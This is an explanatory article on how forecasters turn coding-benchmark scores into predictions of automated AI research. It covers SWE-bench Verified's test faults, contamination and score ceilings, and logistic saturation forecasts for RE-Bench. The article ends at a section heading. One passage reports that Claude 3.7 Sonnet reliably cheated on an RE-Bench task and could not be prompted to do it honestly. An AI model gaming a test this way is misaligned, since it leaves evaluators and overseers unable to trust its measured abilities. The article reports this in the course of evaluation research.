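# From coding-benchmark scores to automated work and faster AI research: how the forecasting models work

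## What these forecasts take in and what they give out

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a uniform way of marking the answers. AI developers publish their models' scores, and buyers and researchers use them to compare models. AI companies do much of their research by writing and running software, so a model that programs well could take over part of that research, which could speed it up and lead to better models sooner. A forecast based on this reasoning takes a benchmark score as input and produces an estimate of how fast research will go, or of the date by which AI will do most of it.

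Much of the argument has depended on SWE-bench, a benchmark from late 2023 that draws on real open-source software. Its problems are GitHub issues that human developers had already resolved. GitHub is a website where programmers store and discuss code, and an issue is a message there that reports a fault or asks for a feature. A model receives the text of one issue and the project's code, and it has to produce a patch, which is a set of edits to that code. Grading software then runs "hidden tests", which are short programs that check how the edited code behaves and that the model never sees. The model's score is the percentage of issues for which its patch passes the tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 issues that human annotators checked for clear descriptions and correct tests, according to the SWE-bench website.

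### One forecast in two versions

In spring 2024 Nikola Jurkovic, later one of the forecasters behind the scenario AI 2027, asked on the forum LessWrong for someone to measure how well humans do on SWE-bench. He considered the benchmark probably the closest thing to a measure of how good language models are at software engineering and AI research tasks. He estimated that the study would cost $20,000, based on about 200 problems, a tenth of the set, at an hour each and $100 an hour.

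In the discussion under the post, he said he expected AI to be able to automate at least 40% of the machine-learning research workflow by the time models reached 90% on SWE-bench, the level at which he would call it saturated. He also expected to be "comfortably inside takeoff" by then, with software progress at least 2.5 times faster than at the time of writing. Takeoff is the forecasters' word for the period in which AI speeds up its own development. In August 2024 the best systems still scored only 20% on the full benchmark, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*.

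Another participant in the thread was unconvinced. They argued that SWE-bench problems differ from machine-learning research in so many ways that nobody could say with any confidence whether saturation would come before or after a given amount of research automation. They also thought that human experts working under the exact rules of the SWE-bench paper would score well below 90%. Many tests depend on how the original developer happened to write the fix, and the rules forbid looking at the tests, so a competent engineer could solve the problem and still fail.

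Later evidence supports the point about the tests. OpenAI published an example in which the hidden test requires a warning message in the exact words the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion, but the issue mentions neither the discussion nor the need for a warning. The Verified set was meant to exclude such cases, but some remained. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models could not solve consistently, and 35.5% of them had tests that require particular implementation details. The highest score that honest work can reach is therefore in dispute. Latent Space, a newsletter and podcast for AI engineers, reported that SWE-bench's creators put saturation at 87 to 95%, a range that includes Jurkovic's 90%. The point about the difference between the benchmark and research is harder to settle, because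 counting faulty tests doesn't help to assess it.

By December 2024 Jurkovic had sharply cut his estimates, to around 15% automation and 25% faster software progress once models reached 90% on the Verified set. His median date for that score was the end of May 2025, though he remained uncertain about the quality of the data and the upper limit of performance. He had moved the date up from August on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model and the best Verified score rose from 55.0% to 71.7%. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, a group of 15 forecasters answering *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), a question that opened in September 2024, gave a later date of 7 January 2026. The best score of 2025 was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, so Jurkovic's date was too early.

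Both versions use a threshold of 90%, but on different sets of problems. Annotators had removed many unfair tasks from Verified, so 90% is easier to reach there than on the full benchmark. That may explain part of the drop in Jurkovic's estimates, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The expected share of automated work fell by a factor of nearly three, while the expected gain in speed fell by a factor of six, from 150% to 25%. Over about eight months, Jurkovic changed his mind far more about what the score would mean for research than about whether models would reach it.

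### From a score to a date

Jurkovic went from a benchmark score to a share of work, and then to a speed of progress, in two sentences. Longer models make the same inference in smaller steps, each of which needs its own assumption. They start with the benchmark score and estimate, in order, real capability, the share of work automated, researcher uplift, the speed-up of research and development (R&D) as a whole, and a date.

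The score can be too low because a faulty test can reject a correct patch, or too high because a model can pass by recalling the original fix from its training data. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rates the risk of such contamination as high for SWE-bench Verified.

Real capability means what a model can do for people who need the work done, and those people may reject a patch that passes every test. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Maintainers of software projects judged patches by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, and would have rejected about half of those that had passed the tests. METR does not treat this as a fixed limit on capability, because the agents, unlike a human developer, had no chance to revise their patches after criticism.

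Because a percentage cannot rise above 100, many forecasters prefer a scale with no upper limit. Models outgrow most benchmarks within a few months, and very good ones in perhaps a year or two, according to one speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*. Kwa, West and colleagues, including Jurkovic, proposed the time horizon as an alternative in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a range of tasks and then ran AI models on the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. For example, a model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and more of the shorter ones.

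The share automated, usually written *f*, is the fraction of a defined body of work that AI can do in place of humans. Forecasters weight the work by the human time it took before AI. If a research group used to spend 1,000 hours a month and AI can take over tasks that filled 150 of them, *f* is 0.15, however many tasks that is. An estimate based on a benchmark will be too high if the benchmark's tasks are easier to automate than the rest of the job. There is good reason to suspect this of SWE-bench Verified, because most of its problems would take a human engineer less than an hour, as Epoch AI notes. In a talk that AI Engineer summarised, Joel Becker of METR pointed out that benchmarks use contained settings with little human coordination. He added that they often compare AI with an expert who is new to the task, while a colleague who knows the code well may finish much faster. Even as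 models have improved, they still do better at some kinds of work than others. In spring 2026 Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported very strong performance on large software tasks that need few new ideas and have results that are easy to check. The same post put the chance of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%.

Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a person's speed or output. Coding uplift covers only the coding part of the work, while researcher uplift covers everything useful that a researcher produces. People can judge their own uplift badly. In the Complex Systems podcast episode *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, Becker described a METR trial in which 16 expert developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. The trial used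 early-2025 tools, so the slowdown is no guide to later ones, but the gap between believed and measured speed is still a reason for caution when basing forecasts on surveys.

The R&D speed-up is the factor by which AI raises the pace of AI research and development as a whole, and it can fall short of researcher uplift because faster researchers may still have to wait for scarce computing power. Jurkovic stated his forecast in terms of software progress, the rate at which better algorithms, data and methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. Forecasters combine this with the growth of hardware in a single quantity:

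effective compute = training computing power × software efficiency

A company that doubles the computing power of its training runs and triples the efficiency of its software has six times the effective compute. Many models use effective compute as their scale of capability, because it measures gains from better algorithms and larger data centres in the same unit.

Finally, the forecast date depends on which trend the forecaster extends, and small differences in slope shift it by years. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, to which Jurkovic contributed, lists several estimates of the time horizon's doubling time, from 7 months for METR's tasks over 2019–2025 down to 2.5 months for SWE-bench Verified since late 2023. Going from a horizon of one hour to a working month, about 167 hours, takes a little over seven doublings, or 52 months at the slower rate and 18 at the faster. The date also depends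 on the shape of the curve. Before accounting for AI that speeds up the research, Jurkovic gave a 50% probability to exponential growth, 40% to faster-than-exponential growth and 10% to slower-than-exponential growth.

### Share of tasks, speed of workers, speed of progress

People discussing automation often conflate three quantities: the share of tasks that AI can do, the speed at which people work with its help, and the speed at which the technology improves. Converting a figure for one into a figure for another requires further assumptions. Jurkovic gave figures for the share of tasks and the speed of progress, but not for the speed of the workers, which can be roughly estimated from the share. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job takes 1 − *f* of the old time, so the workers go 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast.

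| | Spring 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 90% on SWE-bench | 90% on SWE-bench Verified |
| Share of research work automated | at least 40% | about 15% |
| Speed of the workers by the formula | 1.67× (at 40%) | 1.18× |
| Speed of software progress | at least 2.5× | 1.25× |
| Time for what used to be a year's progress | at most 4.8 months | 9.6 months |

In both versions, progress speeds up by more than the saved time can explain. AI would have to do 60% of the work to make progress 2.5 times as fast through saved time alone, and 20% to make it 1.25 times as fast. The numbers do not contradict each other, since Jurkovic's 40% was a minimum and AI may also help people with work that it cannot do alone. Nearly free labour also encourages people to attempt things they would not have paid for before. But a forecaster who relies on such effects has to estimate them, and the short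 form of the forecast does not show that these estimates are needed.

Scarce computing power has the opposite effect. Suppose a ten-week project consists of six weeks of work by researchers and four weeks of waiting for training runs to finish. If AI makes the researchers 1.67 times as fast, their six weeks shrink to 3.6, but the waiting still takes four. The project then takes 7.6 weeks, so progress is only about 32% faster even though the researchers work 67% faster.

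Increases in the speed of progress also compound, unlike increases in the speed of workers. Suppose that software efficiency triples every year without AI's help. At 1.25 times that pace it would grow about fourfold in a year, and at 2.5 times that pace almost sixteenfold, because the multiplier applies to the exponent (3 to the power of 2.5 is 15.6).

The number of lines of code is a poor substitute for any of the three. If AI writes 90% of the lines that engineers add to a company's software, the formula gives a tenfold speedup for those engineers. The true gain is probably far smaller, because AI makes low-value code easy to produce and people then produce a great deal of it. The share *f* is also meaningful only when measured in hours of work, not lines of code.

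In another early comment, nikola made a similar leap from time horizons, arguing that once AI could do ten-hour tasks, employees, especially at the leading AI companies, would probably get work done at least five times as fast. By the formula, a fivefold gain requires AI to take over 80% of their working time. A ten-hour horizon doesn't show whether it can. It means that the model completes tasks of that length half the time, but not how much of a researcher's week consists of such tasks or how long it would take someone to find the failures.

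## What SWE-bench Verified measures and where its ceiling lies

### How a task is built and graded

The issues in SWE-bench come from 12 open-source Python projects. The benchmark's creators built each task from an accepted pull request that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. A pull request is a proposed code change that the project's maintainers can accept or refuse. The tests and the developer's own solution, known as the gold patch, are hidden from the model.

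Some tests fail on the original code and pass once the gold patch is applied, so they check that a new patch fixes the bug. Others pass both before and after the gold patch is applied, so they check that a new patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch gets credit only if it passes every test.

In a good task, the issue contains everything a solver needs. OpenAI gives an example from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, in which a function called kernS crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The issue quotes that expression, and the test checks that the function now handles it correctly, so anyone who repairs the crash will pass. But developers write such tests to confirm their own repair, and have no reason to allow for a different one or to catch every mistake another programmer might make. The benchmark uses these tests, so it can reject correct solutions and accept wrong ones.

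### How OpenAI cut 2,294 tasks to 500

SWE-bench originally had 2,294 tasks. In 2024 OpenAI asked 93 developers experienced in Python to screen a random sample of 1,699 of them. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. The developers had time to get to know the code of the 12 projects, though they were not necessarily experts on it.

Three annotators separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on two points: whether the issue left out too much for a fair test, and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 from any annotator was enough to remove the task. They found that 38.3% of the tasks had inadequate descriptions and 61.1% had tests that might reject a valid solution. After also removing tasks with other major faults, OpenAI had discarded 68.3% of the sample, which left about 540 tasks. It then selected 500 of these,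 keeping as many as possible of the tasks that would take more than an hour and choosing the rest at random.

Both main questions were about unfairness to the solver. Annotators could report tests that were too easy to pass, but only in a free-text field for other problems. The screening was therefore much better suited to finding faults that make scores too low than faults that make them too high.

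GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the Verified ones with the best software available for running it. Part of the gain came from the new set's higher proportion of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the annotators had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

These results also cast doubt on the first version of Jurkovic's forecast, which used 90% on the full benchmark as its threshold. OpenAI says its filter was probably too strict, so many of the discarded tasks may have been sound. But if even one in six of the tasks with suspect tests was impossible, no model could have honestly reached 90% on the full set.

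### What the 500 tasks contain

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), published by Epoch AI, reports that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are requests for new features and 4% are refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. Nearly half of the tasks come from the web framework Django, and five projects, including Django, supply more than 80%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

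Most of the repairs are small. OpenAI's annotators estimated how long each would take an experienced engineer, and Brand and Denain compared these estimates with the size of the gold patches.

| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | under 1% (three tasks) | not given |

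The estimates are for an engineer who knows the code and can find the solution, so they may be too low for anyone else. When METR had engineers work on six of the issues, four from the annotators' shortest category took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six issues are too few to correct the whole scale, and Brand and Denain note that METR did not specify how well the engineers knew the projects.

The way the creators and annotators selected tasks explains much of this. A pull request that resolves one issue and comes with its own test is usually a small, self-contained change. The annotators then removed issues with vague descriptions, although interpreting vague requests is a normal part of an engineer's job. The set also leaves out most design work. Brand and Denain conclude that saturation would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python projects without help. This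 claim is much narrower than Jurkovic's, which concerned 40% of the machine-learning research workflow.

### Faults that make the score too low

Tests that require one particular implementation lower the score, as with the warning message that had to match word for word. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives another example, from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request to improve the diagrams that one of Pylint's programs draws. The original developer's solution added a function called get_annotation, which the tests import by name, but the issue never mentions it. A patch without a function of that name fails as soon as the tests start, even if its diagrams are perfect.

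Missing details in the issue have the same effect. In one SymPy task, the original pull request fixed three faults in a function and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one. OpenAI's models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that o3 often failed in 64 attempts at each gives an idea of how common such tasks still were. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every problem that any of them had flagged. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had serious faults that led the tests to reject working solutions. In about 49 of them the tests required details of one implementation, in about 26 they checked for functions that the description had left out, and about seven had other faults.

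The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones a strong model often failed. Faulty problems are naturally more common among those than in the rest of the benchmark.

### Faults that make the score too high

A patch can also pass the tests without working. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch may break another part of the program unnoticed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of the developers' tests on patches from three tools. On average, 7.8% of the patches that had passed now failed, and the tools' scores fell by 4.5 percentage points.

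A patch can pass every existing test and still contain mistakes that no developer thought to test for. *UTBoost* (2025) describes a method that adds new tests and corrects errors in how the benchmark reads test results. Researchers used it to find 169 patches on the Verified leaderboard that had wrongly counted as solutions, and about a quarter of the places in the ranking changed.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write tests for the parts of the code that the gold patch affects. They then had the model write plausible but faulty patches that passed the existing tests, and added new tests to catch them. Of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best systems on the leaderboard, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. The highest score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the top-ranked system fell to fifth place. The researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand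 and found basic logic errors in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35.

In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests were too strict because they required details specific to the gold patch, and the researchers had to correct the tests. Without those tasks, 1,683 patches (about 15%) still fail.

It can also be hard to decide what counts as a wrong patch. In one Django task, 25 patches passed a password to another program without first converting it to text, so they fail if the password is a number. Yu and colleagues count them as wrong, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, and an engineer could fairly object that handling them is another hidden requirement. The estimates of 8% to 20% therefore depend partly on how much a solver ought to foresee. They also come from systems that scored below 80%, and stronger models' patches may contain fewer mistakes.

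Contamination can also raise the score, because the 12 projects, their issues and their repairs are all public. To test for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the gold patch or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so given only the task's identification number. These examples show that the models had seen some of the solutions, but OpenAI did not report how many tasks were affected or how many points the models gained.

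Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. In one experiment they withheld the code and revealed the issue to a model piece by piece, while human experts noted when the model produced details it had not yet been given. Every model did this on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the actual patch or its tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is better evidence of memorised answers, because the 65% figure also counts correct names of files and functions, which a model might know from general familiarity with Django.

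Independent evidence suggests that familiarity and memory are hard to separate. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% for files from outside it. So models can often name the right file even for tasks outside the benchmark.

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues disguised the projects without changing what the programs did. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the code around the bug. For example, a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite.

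| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The largest drop is not representative, because the researchers tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. The new names caused most of the drop in scores, while rewording the issues lowered no model's score by more than two points. The disguise might also lower scores simply by making code harder to read, so the researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It solved 17.27% with or without the disguise. This supports leakage as the explanation, but only weakly, since 17.27% of 110 is just 19 tasks.

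The experiment suggests that familiarity with the projects raised these models' scores by roughly 6 to 11 points across the full set. DeepSeek's model had the highest score and its score fell the least, though it needed more than twice as many actions to navigate the disguised code. None of the four was among the strongest models of 2026, and the drop might be smaller for a better one. Familiarity is also a real advantage when a model works on Django, but it makes the scores misleading for forecasts about AI research, because AI companies keep much of their code private and a model may never have seen it.

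Some issues contain a proposed solution. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a finding by Aleithan and colleagues that 32.67% of the successful patches they examined were for issues of this kind. These suggestions make the benchmark easier but not unrealistic. Brand and Denain do not regard them as a fault, since users often suggest a fix when they report a bug and many projects ask them to.

### The software around the model

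A language model only produces text, so to work on a project it needs a scaffold, software that lets it open files, edit code, run commands and see the results. A poor scaffold makes a model's score too low, and an elaborate one can raise the score above what the model would achieve in ordinary use. Some scaffolds have the model write several patches and submit only the most promising one.

Changing the test setup can shift a model's score by more than the difference between generations of models. Brand and Denain report that Claude 3.7 rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model, but Epoch AI measured 33% with its own tools. In February 2026 Epoch AI improved its scaffold, test environments and limits on how much text a model could process, and scores rose significantly, according to its page on SWE-bench Verified.

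One remedy is to run every model the same way. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, discussed a SWE-bench leaderboard that gives all models the same instructions. He considered this important for a fair comparison, but pointed out that the scores don't reflect the quality of the companies' own scaffolds. A forecaster may want to include those scaffolds, because researchers at an AI company will use the best software they have. Either way, the earlier and later scores in a trend should come from comparable set-ups.

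The number of tasks also varies. Some tests need internet access or old versions of other software, and they may fail whatever the model does. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks for such reasons and runs 484. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Leaving out Epoch's 16 tasks can raise a score by at most 3.2 points, which would happen if a model solved all of the 484 and none of the 16. The real difference is probably much smaller.

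### Working out the ceiling

OpenAI's audit gives a rough value for the highest score that honest work can reach. Suppose that a solver completes every fair task but cannot guess hidden requirements. The solver then fails the 82 faulty tasks and passes the other 418:

ceiling = (500 − 0.594 × 138) / 500 ≈ 83.6%

This calculation treats all 82 tasks as impossible, but OpenAI describes them as extremely difficult or impossible. A solver who knows a project's conventions may sometimes guess the name of a function, and each correct guess adds 0.2 points. The calculation also assumes that the remaining 418 tasks are fair. OpenAI did not audit 362 of these because o3 solved them consistently. But o3 may have memorized some of the solutions, and a solver that hadn't could fail. Any undiscovered faults would lower the ceiling further.

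Brand and Denain had estimated a higher ceiling in 2025. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best systems on the leaderboard had solved, and judged 14 of them (35%) to be invalid. If that rate holds for all 85 tasks, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. If it also holds for tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved, the figure rises to 10%. They estimated that 5 to 10% of the benchmark is invalid, which puts the ceiling between 90 and 95%.

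OpenAI's estimate is higher partly because it covered more tasks and partly because its reviewers found faults in a larger share of them. The reviewers may have been stricter, or they may have found more faults because at least six people looked at every task. What a high score means depends greatly on which estimate is used. The table shows the minimum number of faulty tasks a model must have passed to reach a given score, assuming it solved every fair one.

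| Source of the estimate | Faulty tasks | Ceiling | Passed at a score of 90% | Passed at a score of 93.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, low | 25 | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Brand and Denain, high | 50 | 90% | 0 | about 20 |
| OpenAI | 82 | 83.6% | 32 | about 52 |

The last column corresponds to a real model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026 and which averaged 93.9% over five trials. If OpenAI's count is right, the model passed more than 60% of the tasks that engineers had considered nearly or completely impossible.

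It could have done so by reproducing memorized solutions. OpenAI had already seen signs of this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that it had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only that was not in the issue. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, which could only have come from its training data. If those 31 tasks are among the 82, a model that passed them and every fair task would score 89.8%, almost exactly Jurkovic's threshold.

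To check for memorisation, Anthropic had another Claude model estimate, for each patch, how likely it was that Mythos Preview had memorised the answer, discounting similarities that any competent programmer would produce. The company concluded that memorisation did not explain the model's improvement over older models. But memorisation could still raise all of the models' scores if the older ones remember many of the same solutions.

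A less suspicious explanation is that strong models are good at guessing what a project's developers would have wanted. Some of the 82 tasks may also have been fairer than the reviewers thought. We cannot tell from the score alone how much each explanation contributes. A model that scores above 90% has failed fewer than 50 tasks in total. This is good evidence that it can solve nearly all of the fair tasks, but weak evidence that it is a better engineer than a model that scores 84%. Much of the difference between them may come from tasks that engineering skill alone is not enough to solve.

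OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores after its audit and urged other developers to do the same, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, still has a section on the benchmark. In September 2026 Epoch AI marked SWE-bench Verified as "Flawed". Epoch's page on the benchmark gives no reason for the mark and still cites the older error estimate of 5 to 10%.

### The missing human score

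A ceiling is the highest score anyone could get. A human score would show what competent engineers achieve in practice, which may be far lower. An engineer who failed all 82 faulty tasks and one in ten of the fair ones would score about 75%. A model scoring 80% would already be ahead of that engineer, although a forecaster waiting for 90% would think it had some way to go. If engineers could score 95%, the same model would still be well behind them.

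Forecasters in 2024 did not know what share of the Verified tasks a typical engineer could solve. OpenAI expected it to be below 100% but did not measure it. Its annotators judged whether tasks were fair and how long they would take, but did not have to solve them under the benchmark's rules. A full human baseline still appears to be missing, and METR's six timed issues cover only about 1% of the set.

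Jurkovic's proposed study would have filled much of the gap for $20,000. With 200 problems and a human success rate near 80%, the sampling error would have been about five percentage points either way, small enough to show whether engineers score closer to 70% or 90% but too large to distinguish 84% from 88%. The result would also have depended on whom the researchers hired. A Django maintainer knows the project's naming conventions and might guess many of the hidden requirements, while a good engineer new to the code would miss most of them. METR's timings of 67 and 84 minutes suggest that an hour per problem would have been too short for at least some tasks.

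Without a human score for comparison, Jurkovic could say that a model reaching the 90% threshold on SWE-bench had nearly exhausted the benchmark, but not whether it had matched an average engineer, surpassed the best one or memorized the answers.

### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned the Verified set in February 2026, it recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go, and solutions change an average of 107 lines in four files. Its creators tried to limit contamination by choosing projects whose licences place strict conditions on the reuse of code. OpenAI also found signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but they were rarer and milder than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch.

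The tests for these harder tasks had weaknesses similar to those in Verified's tests. When Yu and colleagues added stronger tests to 150 of the tasks, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

OpenAI then published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation less than six months after making it.

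By then the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the ceiling would be 70%, about ten points below that score. Not every broken task is impossible, which explains part of the gap. Some have tests that check too little, which makes them easier to pass. The researcher and agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in that category, and the engineers put 9.4%. Counting those tasks as passable raises the ceiling to about 75 to 77%.

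That is still below 80.3%, so the best model must have passed at least 26 tasks that OpenAI's researcher and agents considered broken in ways that should have made it fail, or at least 36 by the engineers' count. Either the model had some knowledge of the hidden requirements, it guessed them, or the reviewers were too quick to call a task broken. A score above 90% on SWE-bench Verified leaves open the same possibilities, which arose on SWE-bench Pro within months of OpenAI's recommendation.

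## Forecasting when a benchmark will saturate

To put a date on a score of 90%, a forecaster has to extend the record of past scores into the future. A straight line won't do, because it eventually passes 100%. The usual choice is a logistic curve, which looks like a stretched-out S. It rises slowly while models can do hardly any of the tasks, fastest when they are halfway to the upper limit, and slowly again when only the hardest tasks remain. Its formula is

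S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where S(t) is the best score at time t, L is the upper limit, k sets the steepness and m is the date at which the score reaches half of L. The forecaster assumes a value for L, finds the k and m that best fit the past scores, and solves for the date at which the curve reaches a threshold s:

t = m + (1/k) × ln(s / (L − s))

Here L − s is the distance between the threshold and the limit. As that distance shrinks, the logarithm grows and the date gets later. If the limit is no higher than the threshold, the curve never reaches the threshold.

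### How the assumed limit moves the date

The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 55.0% just before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and 80.9% at the end of 2025. If we treat those dates as exactly a year apart, we can draw a logistic curve through both points for any limit we choose. We consider limits below 100% because some tasks are faulty.

| Assumed limit | Steepness k (per year) | Wait after the end of 2025 | Date of 90% |
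|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.24 | 7.3 months | August 2026 |
| 95% | 1.43 | 9.6 months | October 2026 |
| 92% | 1.59 | 13.7 months | February 2027 |

Lowering the limit from 100% to 95% delays the forecast saturation date by a little over two months, and lowering it to 92% delays it by another four. Past scores are little help in choosing between the limits because all three curves pass through the same two points. Their values for mid-2026 are also close, at 88.7%, 87.5% and 86.6%, and a change of scaffold can easily shift a score by more than the gap between them.

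The starting point matters even more. o3 raised the best score to 71.7% in a single day. Starting a curve with a 100% limit from 71.7% instead of 55.0% makes it much flatter and delays the date it reaches 90% by ten months, to June 2027. A real forecast would use more than two points, which reduces the effect, but there are never many points because the best score on a benchmark changes only a few times a year.

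### RE-Bench

AI 2027 applied this method to RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks from METR. In each task, the solver receives working code and tries to improve its performance as much as possible. The tasks include optimising a GPU kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics chip), fine-tuning GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model), and speeding up a script that takes 300 seconds to fine-tune a model.

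The tasks measure different things, so METR converts each result to a common scale on which the starting code scores 0 and a reference solution by human experts scores 1. The overall score is the average across tasks. METR also had people attempt the tasks, which gives RE-Bench a human comparison that SWE-bench Verified lacks. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. In April 2025 the best AI score was about 0.6, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a scaffold that made several attempts and kept the best one.

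The forecasters used five of the seven tasks. They excluded one because a model could do well on it by luck, which is a problem when the scaffold keeps the best of many attempts. They excluded the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it, and METR had not found a way to prompt the model to attempt it honestly.

A score on this scale can exceed 1, because a solver can beat the reference solution, so the forecasters had to decide what score counts as saturation. METR's researchers had estimated a ceiling for each task, and these ceilings averaged 1.67. The forecasters chose 1.5 to be sure the level was achievable. It is higher than about 95% of the human attempts, and they judged it to be roughly what the best human would average. They also required that the model cost no more per task than a person would.

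Since nobody knows the upper limit, the forecasters drew it at random from a bell curve centred on 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Moving the limit by 0.25 shifted the saturation date by around half a year, which they considered a small change. The change is small because the score that counts as saturation, 1.5, is well below 2.0. If the steepness stays the same, lowering the limit from 2.0 to 1.75 raises the logarithm in the formula from 1.10 to 1.79, and lowering it to 1.67 raises the logarithm to 2.18, almost double the original value. The mean of 2.0 may well be too high. The forecasters had calculated a limit of 1.67, and Epoch AI got 1.82 by averaging the maximum scores for all seven tasks. In about 2% of cases the distribution gives a limit below 1.5, which means RE-Bench would never saturate.

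The fitted curve reached 1.5 sometime in 2026. Its error band covered only the uncertainty about the limit, and the forecasters gave their own ranges separately. Jurkovic's 80% interval was August 2025 to November 2026. His co-author Eli Lifland and the forecasting company FutureSearch used a much wider one, from September 2025 to January 2031. They all expected progress to be slightly slower than the curve, because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025.

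According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), METR soon reported that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed the median human score on the five tasks when given a total of 32 hours. By the end of the year the best score was 1.13, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, had surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025, and their median prediction for that score was 1.1. Some predicted scores above the theoretical maximum, probably without considering that there was one.

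Smaller groups did worse on the same question. The 16 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024) estimated 0.933. Ten forecasters in a Harvard AI safety student group, who answered a Metaculus question of the same name (2025) that February, estimated 1.45. They all had access to much the same few past scores.

The newest published RE-Bench average appears to be 1.27, from Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026). The model cut the fine-tuning script's running time to 47 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for the human reference solution. The card also lists a score of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, which the survey's organisers had credited with 1.13 on five tasks. Scores for the same model can differ because they also depend on the choice of tasks and the test set-up.

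A score of 1.27 is 0.23 short of saturation at 1.5. A curve through 0.61 at the end of 2024 and 1.13 a year later reaches 1.5 in October 2026 if its limit is 2.0, and in February 2027 if its limit is 1.67. Forecasters on prediction platforms expected it to take longer. The first 13 people to answer Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025) had a median of March 2027. The median moved to December 2027 with 40 forecasters and to July 2027 with 50.

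RE-Bench is already close to saturation if each attempt is scored simply as a success or a failure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page scores METR's logs this way and reports a success rate of 97% for Claude Opus 4.6, up from 62% for Opus 4.5. The continuous score is more useful for forecasting because it also measures improvement beyond the pass mark, but the forecaster has to decide what score to treat as the maximum.

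### Forecasting in two steps

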